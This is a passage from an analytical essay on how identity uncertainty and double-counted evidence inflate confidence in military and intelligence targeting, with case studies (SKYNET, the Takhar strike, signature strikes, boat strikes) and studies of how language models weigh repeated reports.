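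Another weakness of the matrix is that it has no room for a third person. If the courier stayed in the market and a stranger walked out, the software would still divide all the probability between the courier and the shopkeeper. Farrell illustrates the danger with a well-known puzzle. One doctor gives a patient a 99% chance of a migraine and a 1% chance of a stroke, while another gives a 99% chance of allergies and a 1% chance of a stroke. Two common methods of combining these opinions put the chance of a stroke at 100%, because it is the only diagnosis that neither doctor ruled out. Farrell prefers a method that puts 99.99% of the belief on something neither doctor considered. Adding an entry for "someone else" to an ordinary list of probabilities can give much of the same protection. With a 10% chance that a stranger is on track 1, and the rest divided as before, the 0.62 falls to 0.56.

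### When a place points to a person

Knowing where a person goes does help to identify them. Someone who leaves the market at dusk and walks to the courier's house is more likely to be the courier than someone who walks to the bus station. Guibas makes a similar point about motion, noting that a person who moves slowly may be wounded or elderly. *ReWorld-Track* (2026), which follows targets across several cameras, uses both appearance and its forecast of when a target should reappear as evidence of identity. Better forecasts correlated with better retention of identity.

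This reasoning is sound, but it drops the assumption that everyone moves by the same rules. Applying Bayes' rule requires knowing how likely each candidate is to go to that house. Suppose the courier goes there on 60% of evenings and the shopkeeper on 20%. The ratio is 3, as it was for the limp, so if the person on track 1 had arrived at the house, that would also have raised the probability from 0.62 to 0.83. If the shopkeeper is the courier's brother and lives there too, the ratio is 1 and the arrival doesn't change the probability.

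Knowledge of people's habits identifies the courier here, and the coordinates only connect the track to that knowledge. The position has to be accurate enough to tell one front door from the next. Beyond that, shrinking the ellipse from two metres to twenty centimetres makes no difference, while a mistake about who lives in the house matters a great deal. The agency also needs to have learned whose house it is from a source other than this track. Otherwise an earlier swap could have attached the courier's name to the shopkeeper's home, and every later visit would seem to confirm the error.

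Movement is better evidence of a target's class than of its identity. In one of Farrell's examples, an estimate of an object's maximum speed assigns about 90% of the belief to fixed-wing aircraft, 10% to a missile, and almost none to slower objects. A truck's speed along a road can likewise rule out a pedestrian without indicating who is driving. So the first premise is strongest when the candidates are alike and have similar habits, such as two members of the same household or two pickups that use the same road. It is weaker when their routines differ and analysts know those routines well.

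### Why one confidence score misleads

A summary or a screen may give a single "confidence" for a whole record. Suppose one record has a 99% chance of giving the position to within five metres and a 60% chance of giving the right name, and a second record has these figures reversed. Both records average 79.5%, and if the two errors are independent, each has a 59% chance of being right about both position and name. But the first could send someone to the right spot to find the wrong person, while the second almost certainly names the right person but may put them on the wrong street. Confirming the name in the first record takes a look at the person's face, whereas the second record needs another position reading.

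García-Fernández and colleagues show how arbitrary a combined figure can be, using a measure of tracking error that adds a penalty for each wrong label. Three targets stand at −10, 0 and 10, and the tracker places each to within 0.1. With the right labels, the error is 0.1. If two labels are swapped, the error is 0.13 with a small penalty and 0.82 with a larger one, although the positions are equally good. The designer chooses the size of the penalty. The researchers mostly assume a small one because they expect finding targets to matter more than labelling them in most applications. For a strike on a named person, labelling could well matter more.

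Aoki, Mandal and colleagues (2016), in *Labeling uncertainty in multitarget tracking*, complained that the tracking field had no measure of doubt about labels that was both sound and clear to users. Moreno Leon, Driessen and Mandal (2016), in *Efficient characterization of labeling uncertainty in closely-spaced targets tracking*, warned that ignoring this doubt after targets separate may lead the user to a wrong decision.

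A system can keep the two kinds of uncertainty separate even when one of its sources is a sentence. In *Language as a Sensor*, Naveen, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a system for robots that hear remarks such as "I left my backpack on the table". It uses one set of numbers for which table the speaker means and another for where on that table the backpack is. The other language-based predictors they tested were miscalibrated, and combining their predictions with the robot's camera data made the robot's estimates worse.

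Another option is to make the identification less specific until the evidence supports it. Farrell tried this on a catalogue of 754 types of object. Evidence about maximum speed, maximum altitude and whether the object was friendly left 19 possible types, which is a lot to show someone in a hurry. Moving up one level in the catalogue reduced these to two broader categories without losing any information. Going up another level would have left only one category but lost more information than his limit allowed, so the procedure stopped at two. For the person on track 1, the equivalent would be "one of the two people who met in the market". That description is certain if no stranger came out, and it makes clear that nobody knows which of the two it is.

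## Identifying people from metadata and behaviour

Tracking theory makes the first premise plausible, but the courier and the shopkeeper are invented. There is little evidence from real targeting because governments rarely release the files. The best evidence comes from leaked slides that give error rates, an independent investigator's reconstruction of the intelligence behind a strike in Afghanistan, and a few strikes on people whose identities officials did not know or got wrong.

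### From a phone to a person

The US National Security Agency (NSA) can locate a phone from the air. Schneier's *Everything We Know About How the NSA Tracks People's Physical Location* quotes a description of a system called GILGAMESH, in which a device on a circling drone locates a SIM card or handset. The phone's position is also a particular militant's position only if the number belongs to the person the agency thinks it does, that person is carrying the phone, and the agency's file on that person is right.

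Suppose there is an 85% chance that the agency has attributed the number correctly. If so, there is an 80% chance that the owner is carrying the phone, and if both are true, a 90% chance that the file is right. The probability that all three hold is

P(number) × P(carrying, given number) × P(file, given both) = 0.85 × 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.61.

The figures are invented, but the rule doesn't require the three errors to be independent, because each probability is conditional on the earlier claims being true. As with the tracks, a more exact location doesn't change the result unless it lets a camera or a soldier see who is holding the phone. If that raised the second figure to 0.95, the result would rise to 0.73.

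A former drone operator for the Joint Special Operations Command (JSOC), which runs many of the US military's secret raids and strikes, thought the first two links were weak. Democracy Now!'s *Death by Metadata* quotes him as saying, "It's really like we're targeting a cell phone." In Techdirt's *New Whistleblower Reveals NSA Picking Drone Targets Based On Bad Data*, he describes militants putting their SIM cards in a bag at meetings and each taking one at random when they left. If five commanders did this, each would have a one in five chance of getting his own card back, but an agency that did not know about the meeting might still rate its attributions as 85% likely to be correct.

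The chance that the person holding the phone is a fighter can be higher than 0.61, because a failure in the chain may still lead to another fighter. Jenks and Corn, in *Eyes Wide Shut*, point out that when one Taliban leader swaps cards with another, the missile still kills a Taliban leader, which they call "not a problem". If half the failures led to another fighter, the chance of hitting a fighter would be about 0.81. A summary therefore needs to state whether it claims to identify a named person or a member of a class. When a militant gives his phone to a relative, Jenks and Corn blame the militant, provided that the commander took reasonable precautions. But the commander still needs to know how likely such a handover is before deciding whether to strike.

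### SKYNET and the base rate

The NSA also tried to find militants whose phone numbers it did not have. Slides from June 2012, which Edward Snowden leaked and The Intercept (2015) published, describe a program called SKYNET that searched Pakistani phone records for people who moved and made calls like couriers for al-Qaeda's leaders. A second presentation lists some behaviours of interest, such as changing SIM cards often, using a phone only to receive calls, and taking overnight trips.

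The slides in The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015) show how analysts trained software to pick out couriers' phones. They described each phone by 80 features of its use and travel. They trained the software on six of seven phones that they believed belonged to couriers, then tested how well it could pick out the seventh from 100,000 random Pakistani phones. They repeated the test so that each of the seven was left out once, and assumed that none of the random phones belonged to a target.

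The analysts' first detector compared each phone with the average of the known couriers. At a threshold that missed half the couriers, it wrongly flagged 20% of the other phones. They then tried a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, each sorting phones by a series of simple tests. This cut the false-alarm rate to 0.18%, again with half the couriers missed. Finally, they searched NSA reports for the word "courier", picked out the mobile numbers with "interesting" travel patterns, and added those to the training data. The false-alarm rate fell to 0.008%.

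That sounds like near perfection, but the NSA wanted to search about 55 million phones, and very few of them could have belonged to couriers. Let p be the share that did, d the share of courier phones that the software flags, and f the false-alarm rate. Bayes' rule gives

P(courier, given a flag) = d × p / (d × p + f × (1 − p)).

Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* calculated that the software would wrongly flag about 99,000 phones with f at 0.18%. With f at 0.008%, it would still wrongly flag about 4,400. The slides don't include an estimate of the number of couriers, so the table uses three assumed values.

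| Courier phones among 55 million | Couriers flagged | Chance that a flag is right, at 0.18% | Chance that a flag is right, at 0.008% |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 50 | 0.05% | 1.1% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 0.5% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 4.8% | 53% |

Al-Qaeda's leaders are unlikely to have had 10,000 couriers, so most flags were probably false even with the better detector. A report that gave only the false-alarm rate would be accurate, but many readers would take it to mean that a flagged person was almost certainly a courier.

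The best reply to the calculation is that the NSA did not have to act on every flag at that threshold. The software was impressive as a way to decide whom to look at next. The analysts found that the agency was already monitoring 21 of the 500 highest-scoring phones. A random 500 would have included 0.64 monitored phones on average, so the software was about 33 times better than chance at finding phones that interested the NSA.

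It is much weaker as evidence about any one person. The other 479 phones may have belonged to unknown couriers or to lorry drivers. The Intercept notes that the visible part of the list included members of Pakistan's intelligence service. Some of the 21 may also have been among the numbers the analysts took from NSA reports to train the software. The slides don't indicate that the analysts removed those numbers before counting.

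Seven phones are also too few to support precise error rates. Finding three hidden phones out of seven, for example, is statistically compatible with a true detection rate anywhere between 10% and 82%. The slides also give a mean reciprocal rank of about one tenth. This measure averages one divided by each courier's rank, so the top places dominate it, and a value of one tenth doesn't mean that the hidden couriers typically ranked about tenth. One courier in second place and another in fifth would produce a tenth even if the software had ranked the other five near the bottom. Jim Treinen of the security company ProtectWise told SC Magazine that such a small training set could make the results too optimistic (*Is an NSA algorithm really killing thousands of innocent people*).

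The analysts were fairly careful. On their last slide, they call the results preliminary, add that "much remains", and describe the number of monitored phones near the top as "hopefully indicative" of good performance. Someone summarising the slides could easily report the 0.008% without the "hopefully".

### The journalist at the top of the list

According to the NSA, the highest-scoring phone that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore belonged to "PROB" Ahmed Zaidan. Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan was Al Jazeera's Islamabad bureau chief. He had interviewed Osama bin Laden several times and received recordings from him for broadcast. The slide labels him an Al Jazeera employee and a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood. He "absolutely" denied belonging to either group.

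"PROB", presumably short for "probably", qualifies the name but not "member", which is the more damaging and less certain claim. A reader could conclude that the NSA was slightly unsure whose phone this was but had no doubt about what its owner did.

The software may have measured Zaidan's behaviour correctly, but a reporter who covers al-Qaeda travels between the same cities as a courier and may be just as careful with phones. The Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ, 2015) made this objection when it warned against treating ordinary newsgathering as evidence of terrorism. The pattern is probably much more common among couriers than among Pakistanis in general, but hardly more common than among journalists who interview militants. The analysts had tested the software on random phones, and a random sample of 100,000 would contain very few such journalists.

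Zaidan already had a number in the government's database of suspected terrorists, so his label did not come from SKYNET. The number suggests an earlier file, but the slides do not explain what was in it. The analysts presented his high score as a sign that the method worked. If the earlier file also relied on his contacts with al-Qaeda, the score and the file were both based on the same reporting trips.

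Letters from bin Laden's house suggest otherwise. In 2010 bin Laden discussed Zaidan's plans for a documentary and told his deputies to stay out of the details of how it was run, which is how one might treat a friendly journalist. He also worried that the Americans might track Zaidan to a meeting. The letters fit Zaidan's account of his job, though they do not establish what he privately believed. In The Intercept's *Al Jazeera Journalist Responds to U.S. Labeling Him Al Qaeda* (2015), Zaidan calls journalists "some sort of go-between" when two sides aren't talking.

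It is not known whether anyone died because of a SKYNET score. Some press coverage in 2016 suggested that the program might have killed thousands of innocent people, which SC Magazine considered improbable. The claim depends on every false alarm being a potential strike, but the slides describe a search for people to monitor. Popular Science notes that the NSA may have changed or abandoned the software since. Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata", which confirms that phone data contributed to strikes but not that this program did.

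Zaidan and Bilal Abdul Kareem, an American journalist, sued the US government because they believed they were on a list of people to kill. In 2018 a federal judge, Rosemary Collyer, dismissed Zaidan's claim because she found the link between SKYNET and any such list speculative. Kareem's case failed the next year after the government invoked state secrets, as SPYSCAPE's *SKYNET* recounts. The NSA did not answer SPYSCAPE's questions about whether it still used the program.

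### The wrong man in Takhar

On 2 September 2010, US aircraft struck a car in a six-vehicle convoy in Takhar province, in northern Afghanistan. ISAF, the NATO-led force there, announced that the target was a senior member of the Islamic Movement of Uzbekistan who was also the Taliban's deputy "shadow governor" of the province. Local officials replied that the convoy belonged to a parliamentary candidate, Abdul Wahab Khorasani, who was among the wounded.

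In *The Takhar attack*, written for the Afghanistan Analysts Network, a research organisation in Kabul, Clark (2011) reconstructed what had gone wrong. She interviewed survivors, witnesses, police and Afghan officials. Because she also interviewed senior officers of the Special Forces unit responsible, this is one of the few strikes for which the public has both the intelligence reasoning and the evidence against it.

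The reasoning began with a prisoner in US custody, according to extracts in emptywheel's *Killing Democracy with Bad Intelligence* (2011). His information led the unit to a relative, Muhammad Amin, who was indeed the deputy shadow governor. Analysts monitored Amin's phone and mapped his contacts. One number he called was in Kabul, and they came to believe that Amin himself had taken over its SIM card. The man using it identified himself as Zabet Amanullah, which they took to be an alias.

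Zabet Amanullah was a real person, Khorasani's uncle and election agent, and he was carrying his own phone. The unit had located the phone accurately and was right that the man it was following had it with him. Its mistake came earlier, when it attributed the number to Amin, and it then applied everything it knew about Amin to Amanullah.

By treating the name Amanullah as an alias, the analysts also dismissed the best clue that the attribution was wrong. Suppose they had been 80% sure that the caller was Amin. The real Amanullah would nearly always give his own name, while Amin, if he were using an alias, might choose that one half the time at most. Hearing the name should therefore have lowered the odds in favour of Amin from 4:1 to at most 2:1, a probability of 67% or less. Finding that a man of that name existed, and was in Takhar at the time, should have lowered it much further.

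The analysts never looked into Amanullah's background, though it would have been easy to do so. *The Takhar Case* (Clark, 2014) describes him as famous in the province and well known in the presidential palace, and local media had covered his part in the campaign. When Clark asked about the real Amanullah, the officers replied that they were not tracking a name but targeting the telephones.

The strongest evidence that Amin and Amanullah were two men is that Amin was still alive after the strike. Michael Semple, a Harvard researcher who had once worked with Amanullah, found Amin in Pakistan and met him in March 2011. Daily Kos' *A Targeted Killing* quotes Semple as saying that Amin had an identity card and described family relationships that the Special Forces had in their notes. Clark compared what the unit had told her about Amin with his own account and with two other sources. Amin also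 said that he and Amanullah had spoken by phone two days before the strike.

ISAF stood by its account. A joint team from ISAF and the Afghan ministries of defence and the interior reviewed the strike within ten days, and its leader, Brigadier General Luigi Scollo, announced that the target had been in the vehicle and had died. The team could not rule out civilian casualties, but it saw no campaign material on the vehicle in the aircraft's video. In ISAF Joint Command's *Assessment of civilian casualties in Takhar complete* (2010), Scollo calls the information behind the strike "extremely accurate". He supports this by saying that intelligence had tracked Amin's sedan along remote roads and that the aircraft hit only that vehicle. These are good reasons to believe the missile hit the intended car, but they have no bearing on who was in it.

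After Clark's report came out, ISAF repeated its claim, based on signals intelligence, that Amin and Amanullah were the same man (Foust, 2011, *Pretty Unreal*, citing the network's reply). The Special Forces unit called its technical evidence irrefutable. The unit may have had intercepts that Clark never heard, but it would still have to explain how Semple met the supposedly dead man six months later. The unit probably killed the wrong person.

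Amanullah's past may have made the mistake easier. He had been a Taliban commander until he gave up his weapons in 2001, and Long War Journal's *‘Taliban military commissioner’ captured in Afghan north* (2010) cites a press report that he had recently returned from a long stay in Pakistan. ISAF believed that Amin had travelled from Pakistan to Takhar that spring. Taliban associations and travel from Pakistan fitted both men, so they were poor evidence for telling them apart.

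According to Clark, nine other people died with him, all election workers. ISAF had reported passengers with weapons, but she found that the unit assumed the men travelling with its target were fighters. Their names had never been on a target list, and they became targets because of the phone in the car.

### The case for targeting phones

Clark accepts that these operations often worked. She writes in *Afghanistan* that killing and capturing people on the target list had "succeeded in decimating" the Taliban's field leadership, and that the tactic is legal with proper safeguards. The CIA used phone patterns to follow the courier who led it to bin Laden's house.

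Jenks and Corn offer a broader defence of strikes based on mobile phones. They argue that commanders have attacked on the basis of intercepted signals for as long as armies have used radio, often within seconds. Phone-based strikes, by contrast, can take 18 months to prepare, and US policy required at least two sources of intelligence. They add that a judgement can be reasonable, as the law of war requires, and still turn out to be wrong.

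They also list as a fact to weigh that the vast majority of people targeted this way really were militants. If so, the average probability for an approved target must have been well above 0.61. The Takhar case can't refute that, because it came to public attention as a suspected mistake, so we can't infer from it how often such mistakes occur. It does show that the separation described in the first premise can occur in practice and last until a strike.

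Internal records may not reveal the error rate either. emptywheel's *The Problem with Unidentified Drone Victims* argues that when the dead remain unidentified, the NSA never finds out which of them were journalists. Similarly, ISAF recorded Amin as killed in the Takhar strike, so any count based on its own assessment would have included the strike as a success.

### Signature strikes

In a signature strike, the attacker targets people for their observed behaviour and associations, without knowing their names. The signature might be armed men loading a truck outside a house that militants use. A "personality strike" is instead aimed at a particular person.

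Signature strikes rest on a weaker claim, that the targets belong to an enemy group. In one respect, this is more honest than putting doubtful names on them. Soldiers have always fired at people whose names they didn't know, usually because of their uniforms. Signature strikes have also killed important people. US officials told the *Washington Post* that one in June 2015 killed Nasir al-Wuhayshi, the head of al-Qaeda in Yemen, although the CIA hadn't known he was there.

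A uniform works as a signature because civilians rarely wear one. Carrying a rifle or travelling in a convoy is weaker evidence where farmers, bodyguards and wedding guests do the same. Suppose 60% of militant gatherings in a district match a pattern and only 5% of civilian ones do. A match then multiplies the odds that a gathering is militant by 12. If one gathering in 50 is militant, a matching gathering still has only about a 20% chance of being militant.

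US rules have used two main standards of proof. In war zones, the military requires "positive identification", which it defines as reasonable certainty that a target is a legitimate military one. This doesn't require knowing the target's name. For strikes elsewhere, President Obama's guidance of May 2013 required "near certainty" both that a terrorist target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. Clarion India's *Killing of Afghan Family in Drone Strike* quotes a further requirement to use "all reasonably available resources" to establish the target's identity. The guidance gives no probability for "near certainty" in either case, so nobody outside the government can check whether these judgments were right 99% of the time or 80%.

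### Two hostages under near certainty

In January 2015 a US drone strike on an al-Qaeda compound near the Afghanistan-Pakistan border killed Warren Weinstein, an American aid contractor whom al-Qaeda had held since 2011, and Giovanni Lo Porto, an Italian aid worker kidnapped in 2012. Obama disclosed their deaths in April and took responsibility. He said hundreds of hours of surveillance had led the government to believe that this was an al-Qaeda compound with no civilians present.

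The White House said the strike had targeted the compound, not any known individual. The strike also killed Ahmed Farouq, an American al-Qaeda leader. The signature was therefore accurate for the building and some of its occupants, but the government learned their names only afterwards.

Surveillance could show that militants came and went, but it was poor at ruling out hostages. Suppose analysts had thought there was a 5% chance that the compound held a hostage, and that captors hide hostages so well that long surveillance misses them 95% of the time. Seeing no hostage would then lower the probability only to 4.8%. Another hundred hours of the same video would add little, because the roof would still block the view. A sentence such as "hundreds of hours of surveillance showed no civilians" would be true but would sound like far stronger evidence than it was.

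### A vehicle in Barisha

The best-documented civilian deaths linked to Maven occurred during the raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, in October 2019. Shabibi (2026) recounts the raid in *Maven's dawn*, drawing partly on Katrina Manson's book. While US forces attacked Baghdadi's compound near the Syrian village of Barisha, Maven's computer vision detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack.

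The three people in the vehicle were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press, according to the survivor, a man named Barakat. His two friends died, and he lost his right arm. The military rejected his claim. After an investigation by the broadcaster NPR, the Pentagon opened a second review but never released the results.

On this account, the software correctly detected a vehicle. Detecting a vehicle does not show whether its occupants are fighters. Somebody used the place and time to infer that they were, and the public does not know what the commander saw or heard before deciding. No language model was involved. The case is relevant here because a person received an accurate detection and had very little time to find out what it meant.

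Shabibi also reports that civilian harm in Somalia rose after Maven arrived there in December 2017, and that no evidence supports the claim that Maven made targeting more accurate. The rise does not establish that Maven caused the harm, because the military still keeps secret which strikes used it.

### The boats

Since September 2025, US forces have attacked boats in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific that the Trump administration accuses of carrying drugs for groups it has designated as terrorist organisations. The strikes killed more than 100 people by the end of that year. The administration argues that it is in an armed conflict with these groups and that intelligence confirms each boat's cargo and links to them. Many legal scholars reply that smuggling drugs doesn't make someone a combatant, even if the intelligence is correct.

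The military seems to have known more about some crews than others. After a classified briefing in October 2025, Sara Jacobs, a Democratic member of Congress, said Pentagon officials had told lawmakers that they did not need to identify the people on board, only to connect the boat to a designated group. NBC News later reported that Admiral Frank Bradley, who commanded the first strike, had told lawmakers that all 11 people on that boat were on a list of approved targets. Both accounts can be true, since officials may have known the names in one case without needing them in others.

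Associated Press reporters visited villages on Venezuela's north-east coast in November 2025 and pieced together the lives of nine of the dead. Relatives and neighbours said the men had been running drugs but were not cartel leaders or "narco-terrorists". Most were on their first or second trip, for at least $500 each. One was a fisherman and another a bus driver. Relatives have reasons to play down a dead man's role, but these relatives admitted the smuggling, which makes the rest of their account easier to believe.

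In these cases the military could see exactly where the boat was, and it may well have been right about the cargo. But neither the location nor the cargo establishes that a particular crew member belonged to a terrorist group rather than working for a day's pay. When two men survived a strike in October 2025, the United States sent them home to Ecuador and Colombia. Ecuador released its citizen because prosecutors had no evidence that he had committed a crime in the country, which does not show what he was doing at sea.

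## Counting the same evidence twice

The drone's view of a limp raised the probability that the person on track 1 was the courier from 0.62 to 0.83. Suppose the drone crew mentions the limp to a partner agency, which puts it in a bulletin without naming the crew. The fusion software treats the bulletin as a second sighting and multiplies the odds by three again, raising the probability to 0.94. An analyst's note based on the bulletin then raises it to 0.98 in the same way. All three increases come from the same sighting, and they happen before anyone writes a summary.

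Double counting means treating two reports based on the same source as independent evidence. It is one reason the identity figure in a fused record may already be too high, which is the second premise.

### When two reports count as two

Two reports, A and B, are independent evidence about a claim H if, for someone who already knows whether H is true, one report gives no further help in predicting the other:

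P(A and B | H) = P(A | H) × P(B | H),

and the same must hold if H is false. Independent reports can still agree. Two honest witnesses to a crash will usually give similar accounts because they both saw it. The test is whether anything other than the truth of H makes the reports agree, such as a shared video or informant. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, calls a shared origin of this kind an "evidence root".

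If the reports may be dependent, the software has to work out how much B adds for someone who has already read A. The ratio for updating the odds is then

P(B | A, H) / P(B | A, not H).

The bulletin repeats the crew's report whoever is on track 1, so its ratio is 1 and the probability should stay at 0.83.

Copying is the simplest way to count the same evidence twice, but reports can also depend on the same assumption without copying each other. In the Takhar strike, everything the unit learned from the phone relied on one mistaken attribution. A rule that requires two sources of intelligence, like the US policy Jenks and Corn describe, gives little protection if both sources rely on the same attribution.

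Many reports are only partly dependent. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) calculated how much evidence, in log odds, three agreeing reports from one source provide when each is right 65% of the time. If the reports' errors are independent, each report adds the same amount. At an error correlation of 0.3, the second report adds 53% as much as the first, and the third adds 18% as much. At a correlation of 0.6, the figures are 24% and 3%. Ignoring everything after a source's first report would prevent double counting but often discard real evidence.

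### The same fault in a position

Suppose two estimates of a truck's position each have a variance of 4, which is a typical error of 2 metres. If the errors are independent, the usual rule gives

1 / P = 1/4 + 1/4, so P = 2,

and the typical error falls to 1.4 metres. If the second estimate is a copy of the first, averaging them changes nothing and the variance stays at 4. For a correlation of ρ between the errors, the variance of the average is 2 × (1 + ρ).

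Software that mistakes the copy for a new estimate will draw too small a circle on the map. The radius of the circle that should contain the truck 95% of the time shrinks from 4.9 metres to 3.5, and the smaller circle contains the truck only 78% of the time. If the software counts the same estimate four times, the circle contains the truck only 53% of the time.

The same evidence can be counted twice even when analysts are careful. For example, one drone sends its estimate to a second drone, which combines it with its own and sends the result back. The first drone then treats that result as new information. Two trackers that never exchange data can still have correlated errors if they follow the same truck, because sudden braking throws off both predictions in the same direction.

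### Covariance intersection

An engineer who knows the correlation can allow for it, but in a large network nobody may know it. In 1997 Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann published a method for this situation called covariance intersection. For two estimates a and b with covariances A and B, it gives a fused estimate x with covariance P:

P⁻¹ = w A⁻¹ + (1 − w) B⁻¹

P⁻¹ x = w A⁻¹ a + (1 − w) B⁻¹ b

The weight w lies between 0 and 1. Designers usually choose the value that makes P smallest by some measure, such as the sum of the variances in each direction, as the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains. With two variances of 4, the first line becomes 1/P = w/4 + (1 − w)/4 = 1/4. P is therefore 4 for any weight, which is correct when one estimate is a copy of the other, because a copy adds no information.

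A short argument for a single direction shows why the method is safe. Let e and f be the errors of the two estimates. Any weighted average of the estimates has the error ue + vf, where u and v add up to one. For every possible e and f, and any w strictly between 0 and 1,

(ue + vf)² ≤ (ue)² / w + (vf)² / (1 − w).

Averaged over many cases, the left side is the true variance of the fused estimate. The right side becomes u²A/w + v²B/(1 − w), which doesn't include the correlation. The method's formula uses the u and v that minimize this expression, and the minimum is P. So the true variance can't exceed P, whether the estimates are independent, identical or something in between.

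*Collaborative Bearing Estimation Using Set Membership Methods* (2023) states that the guarantee holds only if neither original estimate is already overconfident. If a drone counts a reading twice before sending its estimate, covariance intersection can't correct the resulting overconfidence.

Covariance intersection is safe, but it loses information. *State Estimation* (2026) describes its results as pessimistic because the method treats all data as fully correlated and can't exploit any independence. Fusing ten independent estimates, each with a variance of 4, should give a typical error of 0.6 metres, but covariance intersection leaves it at 2 metres. The method does better when the estimates are strong in different directions. If one estimate has a variance of 1 north-south and 9 east-west, and another has the reverse, covariance intersection gives a variance of 1.8 in both directions.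 The correct variance would be 0.9 if the two estimates were independent.

The software can apply the same kind of weighting to names by raising each report's ratio to a power, with the powers adding up to one. Two reports of the limp then multiply the odds by 3^½ × 3^½ = 3, and the courier's probability stays at 0.83.

### Zadeh's example

Fusion software can also produce false certainty from sources that disagree. Some systems use belief functions, which let a source assign part of its belief to a group of candidates, or to "unknown", without dividing it among them. Dempster's rule, the classic way to combine two such sources, multiplies each belief from one source by each belief from the other and assigns the product to the candidates that both beliefs include. It discards the products of contradictory beliefs and scales up the rest to add to one.

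The rule assumes that sources are independent, as does the ordinary multiplication of odds. If a report puts 0.6 on the courier and 0.4 on "unknown", combining it with itself raises the courier's figure to 0.84. Shao and colleagues point to a later alternative, Thierry Denœux's "cautious rule", which leaves the figure at 0.6.

Lotfi Zadeh, the founder of fuzzy logic, raised a different objection in 1979. Farrell's puzzle of the two doctors and the stroke is a version of his example. Suppose a face-matching program gives a 99% chance that the person on track 1 is the courier and a 1% chance that it is the courier's cousin. An informant gives 99% for the shopkeeper and 1% for the cousin. Multiplying the two figures for the cousin gives 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The other 0.9999 is conflict, so the rule discards it and divides 0.0001 by 0.0001. The cousin ends up at 100%, as the stroke does in the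 puzzle.

Defenders of the rule blame the inputs. The program gave the shopkeeper a probability of zero, and the informant gave the courier zero. If both were right to rule those people out, only the cousin is left. Rolf Haenni pointed out in 2005 that Bayes' rule reaches the same conclusion from the same figures. On this view, the mistake is letting a fallible source rule anyone out completely. In 1976, Glenn Shafer, who developed Dempster's work into a general theory, had already offered a remedy called discounting, which moves part of each source's belief to "unknown". If the software moves 10% of each source's belief, the courier and the shopkeeper each get 47%, the cousin gets 1%, and 5% remains unassigned.

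Other researchers changed the rule. Farrell's preferred method is one example, and another is Ronald Yager's, which assigns the conflicting belief to "unknown".

The defenders are right that Dempster's rule is not uniquely at fault, but their answer doesn't help someone who sees only the result. A record that reads "cousin, 1.00" omits the conflict value of 0.9999, which should have made everyone suspicious. Keeping that value beside the identification would be an easy precaution.

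### Do language models notice shared sources?

A language model may also receive the separate reports and have to weigh them itself. It could then count a copied report twice even if the fusion software made no mistake.

Repetition sways models. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, Naphade (2026) gave four models controversial yes-or-no questions and up to ten documents that contradicted their initial answers. The documents were either from different web pages or paraphrases of a single page. The paraphrases changed the answer more often in all four models. One version of Gemini 2.5 changed its answer 75.6% of the time with paraphrases and 63.7% with different pages. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, so smoother prose might explain part of the gap. The effect weakened when the models began with one document on each side.

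Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, tested models on 80 false claims about invented people, so that the models had no prior knowledge to draw on. They showed each model either one news report or three identical copies, sometimes with information about where the copies came from. The table gives the share of false claims each model accepted.

| What the model saw | Llama 3.2 | Phi-4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
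|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One report | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Three copies from three outlets | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| Three copies from one outlet | 0% | 62% | 100% | 61% |
| Three copies and a table of their origins | 42% | 88% | 49% | 1% |
| Three copies and a note that they are one source | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |

The two small models, Llama and Phi-4, treated copies from different outlets as confirmation, and the note made no significant difference to either. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the note but overcorrected. Three copies from one source are no stronger evidence than one report, so its acceptance rate should have returned to about 64%, but it fell below that. Models also accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates as false ones, which suggests that they relied almost entirely on the reports.

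A model may recognise that two reports share a source and still treat them as separate evidence. Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026), in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, tested this with medical papers, since one clinical trial can produce several. They gave GPT-5.5 a trial's main report and asked which of two further papers came from an independent trial. It answered correctly in all ten attempts on each of three topics. In separate sessions, they added the later paper from the same trial and asked the model to weigh the evidence. It marked that paper as independent confirmation in all five attempts on each topic. It handled exact repeats correctly, so the problem was new text based on old evidence. The bulletin and the analyst's note about the limp are both examples of such text.

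In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis (2026) found a similar gap in logic and science problems. Models often adopted an outside answer that they had correctly rejected when asked only to check it.

But some evidence suggests that models can distinguish repeated reports from independent ones. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, invented disputes that stated where each report came from, then measured how far the models' choices moved when one feature changed. Qwen3.5-27B's choices moved by 2 percentage points when a report was repeated, 6 when a second speaker relayed it, and 59 when the second speaker gave a separate original observation, which is close to how a careful reader would behave. GPT-6 Sol was less consistent. Independence moved its choices by 42 points in this test but by less than one point in another that also varied the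 sources' track records and the quality of the evidence.

Shao and colleagues ran the most exacting test, using 2,976 problems that each had a hidden yes-or-no answer and six reports from two sources. The prompt gave the reliability of the reports and the correlation between them, so the researchers could calculate the exact posterior probability. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol both came within 0.001 of it in all but one or two problems. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, gave three fully dependent reports as much weight as 2.9 independent ones.

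A follow-up on 998 of the problems described the dependence in words, without the numbers. Opus then matched the exact answer 319 times and Sol 435 times. Some misses were unavoidable because the models lacked some of the information needed to compute the exact answer. But an intelligence file is probably closer to this version, and it may not describe the dependence at all. The strongest current models can evidently do the arithmetic, so the main risk is that nobody tells them which reports share a source.

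### Ways to discount repeated reports

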